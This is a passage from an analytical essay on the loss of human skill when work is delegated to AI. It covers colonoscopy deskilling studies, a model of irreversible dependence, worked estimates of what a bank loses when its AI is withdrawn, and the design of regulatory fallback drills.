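| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% |
| Okumura and colleagues, one centre | Not comparable | No decline over three years |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant after adjustment. The result for experienced doctors makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one. Those doctors had gained nothing from the AI while it was on, so they may never have relied on it much. In Japan, the doctors kept practising without AI throughout, and three years is long enough for ordinary learning to hide some loss of skill.

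Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work during a period when the doctors still used AI on other days. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If that is right, the Polish figures are a better guide to the first days of an outage and the Norwegian ones to the following months, so a dependence statement needs both.

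In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that current studies do not establish how large or lasting such losses are. The review also describes a Swedish breast screening trial in which AI reduced the work of reading scans by 44% and increased the number of cancers found. If a hospital cut its reading staff by the same proportion, the remaining staff could do only about 56% of the old workload without AI, even if none of them had lost any skill. For many services, the loss of staff will probably matter more than the loss of skill among those who remain.

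### A model of irreversible dependence

*The enrichment paradox* goes much further than these studies. Its model, by Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han, follows two quantities between 0 and 1: human capability, *H*, and the share of work that people delegate to AI, *D*. Capability changes over time at the rate

α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*.

The part of the equation before −β*HD* represents learning, and β*HD* represents forgetting. People learn faster when they already have some skill and do more of the work themselves, and more slowly as they approach full competence. The small number ε lets people with no skill begin to learn. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others are delegating too.

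The forgetting rates are only loosely based on real data. For colonoscopy, Park, Kim and Han assumed that the Polish fall, about 21% of the original rate, was a loss of skill over 12 weeks. That gives a forgetting rate of about 2% a week. The Norwegian and Japanese results would give a rate close to zero. For pilots, they treated a 38% failure rate on a test as a 38% loss of skill. Each forgetting rate is based on a single result, so the model is not shown to be right when it reproduces that result.

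The predictions of collapse are untested. In simulations, human capability falls sharply once AI reaches about 85% of expert performance. Park, Kim and Han used exam and coding scores to place GPT-4 just past that point in March 2023. They accept that current evidence does not support a threshold or show that the loss is irreversible.

The paper's claim about recovery also seems to contain a mistake. It puts the time to go from no capability to half of full capability, after people stop using AI, at about 2,000 units. Solving its equation with the same settings gives about 92, because learning speeds up as skill returns. The paper's own sensitivity analysis gives 78 for the same value of ε. If a unit is a week, 92 units is under two years, and if it is a month, almost eight. Either delay would be serious for a hospital, but both are far shorter than the centuries the paper predicts for a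 whole society.

The 92% gain that the model predicts from doing a fifth of tasks without AI still leaves competence low, at 0.31 instead of 0.16, where 1 is full competence. Requiring two-fifths raises it only to 0.53. An operator that needed 70% fallback capacity could not use this model to justify one AI-free day a week.

### A worked estimate of the service loss

A simpler calculation may be more useful to a regulator. In an example with invented figures, a bank uses AI to screen payments, and its staff must be able to screen 70% of the normal volume without it. As staff leave, the share they can screen without AI falls to 60% after one year and 30% after three. The bank can rebuild this capacity by five percentage points a month, and each missing point costs the bank and its customers $0.2 million a month.

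If the bank loses the AI after one year, it starts with a gap of ten points and closes it in two months. The average gap over those months is five points, so the loss is 5 × 2 × $0.2 million, or $2 million. In general, a gap of *d* points takes *d*/*r* months to close, where *r* is the number of points rebuilt each month, and the average gap is *d*/2. If *c* is the monthly cost of a missing point, the loss is

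*c* × *d*² ÷ 2*r*.

| When the AI goes | Gap | Loss if the bank rebuilds 5 points a month | Loss if it rebuilds 2.5 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 10 points | $2 million over 2 months | $4 million over 4 months |
| After three years | 40 points | $32 million over 8 months | $64 million over 16 months |

The gap is four times as large after three years as after one, but the loss is 16 times as large because the shortage is larger and lasts longer. Halving the rebuilding rate doubles the loss. The rate would probably fall as the gap grew, since experienced staff train the new ones. If the bank could rebuild five points a month after one year but only 2.5 after three, the loss would rise from $2 million to $64 million.

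This assumes that rebuilding starts immediately. If recruitment takes three months first, the delay adds $6 million to the one-year loss and $24 million to the three-year loss. It also assumes that every missing point does equal harm. A bank would presumably postpone the least urgent payments first, so the last few points of a large gap may cost far more than the first few.

When one AI replaces another, service stays poor until the new model is ready and then recovers all at once. With a gap of 40 points, a four-month wait for a new model would cost the same $32 million as eight months of gradual rebuilding. A bank that expected to have a replacement within a month could reasonably plan on a loss of $8 million, provided one was available.

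The service loss is only part of the reversal cost needed to calculate quasi-option value, but it can help a bank decide how many staff to keep. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the bank will lose the AI at the end of the third year. The expected loss is $3.2 million if capacity has fallen to 30%, and $0.2 million if the bank has kept it at 60%. On this basis alone, keeping the extra staff is worth up to $3 million. Managers might spend less, because customers would bear part of the loss.

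### What a drill can test

In a drill, the bank would switch off the AI for a set period and measure the share of payments its staff screened correctly and on time. If the statement's estimate was 60% and staff managed only 45%, the gap would be 25 points instead of 10, and the estimated loss would rise from $2 million to $12.5 million.

A one-day drill would not show how fast the bank could rebuild. For that, a regulator could look at how long recent recruits took to reach the required standard. A one-day drill also would not show whether staff could keep up the pace for a month as they tired and unfinished work accumulated. Occasional drills lasting several days would test this better, although they cost more.

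Errors are harder to measure than speed. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies from each group of doctors in each phase to have a good chance of spotting a five-point change in the detection rate. A clinic doing 20 a day would need about seven working weeks without AI to collect that many. It could spread those days over a year, switching the AI off on dates chosen at random, much as the Polish trial did. A bank could get an answer faster by mixing in old payments it already knows were fraudulent. Shelby recommends similar test cases for checking whether an AI model is getting worse.

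A drill costs more when the gap is larger. At the costs in the example, one day without AI would cost about $67,000 if the bank is ten points short and about $270,000 if it is 40 points short, so the drill is most expensive for the operators that most need it. In a hospital, a drill could also harm patients. A safer version would leave the AI running but hide its answers from the staff, while a supervisor watched for dangerous mistakes and could stop the drill. Hospitals could begin with simulations and quiet days, but a regulator should not take those results as evidence of how staff would cope on a busy day.

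A yearly drill would do little to preserve skill. In simulations by Park, Kim and Han, making AI unavailable a quarter of the time raised long-run capability from 0.13 to 0.35, but a one-day drill each year would make it unavailable less than 0.3% of the time. Staff who need to stay in practice would have to work without AI much more often than a regulator would need to test them.

Operators would have several ways to cheat. A bank that knew the date of a drill could bring back retired staff, cancel holidays or ask customers to send large payments the day before. It could train one excellent team and always put it on duty for drills. Staff might also quietly use other AI tools. *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes "shadow AI", the use of unapproved chatbots for tasks such as troubleshooting.

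The regulator could choose the date and the shift at short notice and insist on the normal staff and workload. It could also check network records for signs of other AI tools. Even so, an operator that expected punishment for a bad result would have reason to look for new ways to cheat. The regulator might learn more if it punished operators for making false statements or cancelling drills, but gave those that honestly reported a bad result time to improve.

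### When the model changes

Critics could reasonably object that a statement would become outdated, because each new model can change what a replacement would cost and which data links it would need. Shelby adds that firms have trouble monitoring a model they can reach only through an outside connection.

A new release from the supplier does not by itself change how many people can do the work without the AI. An operator could therefore revise the technical estimates when it changes models, and retest fallback capacity when staff leave or the AI takes over new tasks.

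This does not fully answer the objection, because a better model often takes over new tasks. A bank's staff may be able to screen payments by hand but have no experience with the investigations the new version also carries out. The regulator would need to require a new estimate whenever the AI's work expands, even if the bank has not dismissed anyone. If this happens every month, the bank would do better to keep a running list of tasks and the people who can do them than to write a new document each time.

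### When everyone has to leave at once

A more serious problem, which also affects banks' exit plans, is that each operator assumes in its estimate that other operators are carrying on as usual. If a flaw or a government order took the same AI out of use at ten banks, those banks would compete for trained staff and other models.

Suppose the ten banks are identical, and each expects to rebuild five points a month after three years of using the AI. Together they would need enough recruits to rebuild 50 points a month, but the region can supply only enough for 20. Each bank would then rebuild two points a month, so its gap would take 20 months to close instead of eight, and its loss would rise from $32 million to $80 million. Each bank's statement could have been correct if it were the only bank to leave, but together the statements would have understated the loss by $480 million.

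No large simultaneous exit from AI has yet tested this reasoning. Anthropic's withdrawal of its two models in June 2026 was not such a test, because it came only days after their release. Thapa and colleagues support the reasoning indirectly, warning that a compromised model, cloud service or update could cause the same failure at many otherwise independent organisations. They do not estimate how those organisations would compete for replacements.

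One bank cannot solve this problem by writing a more careful statement, because it does not know what the other banks are planning. A regulator that collects all the statements could add up how many trained people the banks expect to hire and count how many banks name the same backup supplier. It could then tell every bank to repeat its estimate with a slower rebuilding rate. Banks that keep their own trained staff would be much less exposed, because they would need to hire fewer people while other banks were also hiring.
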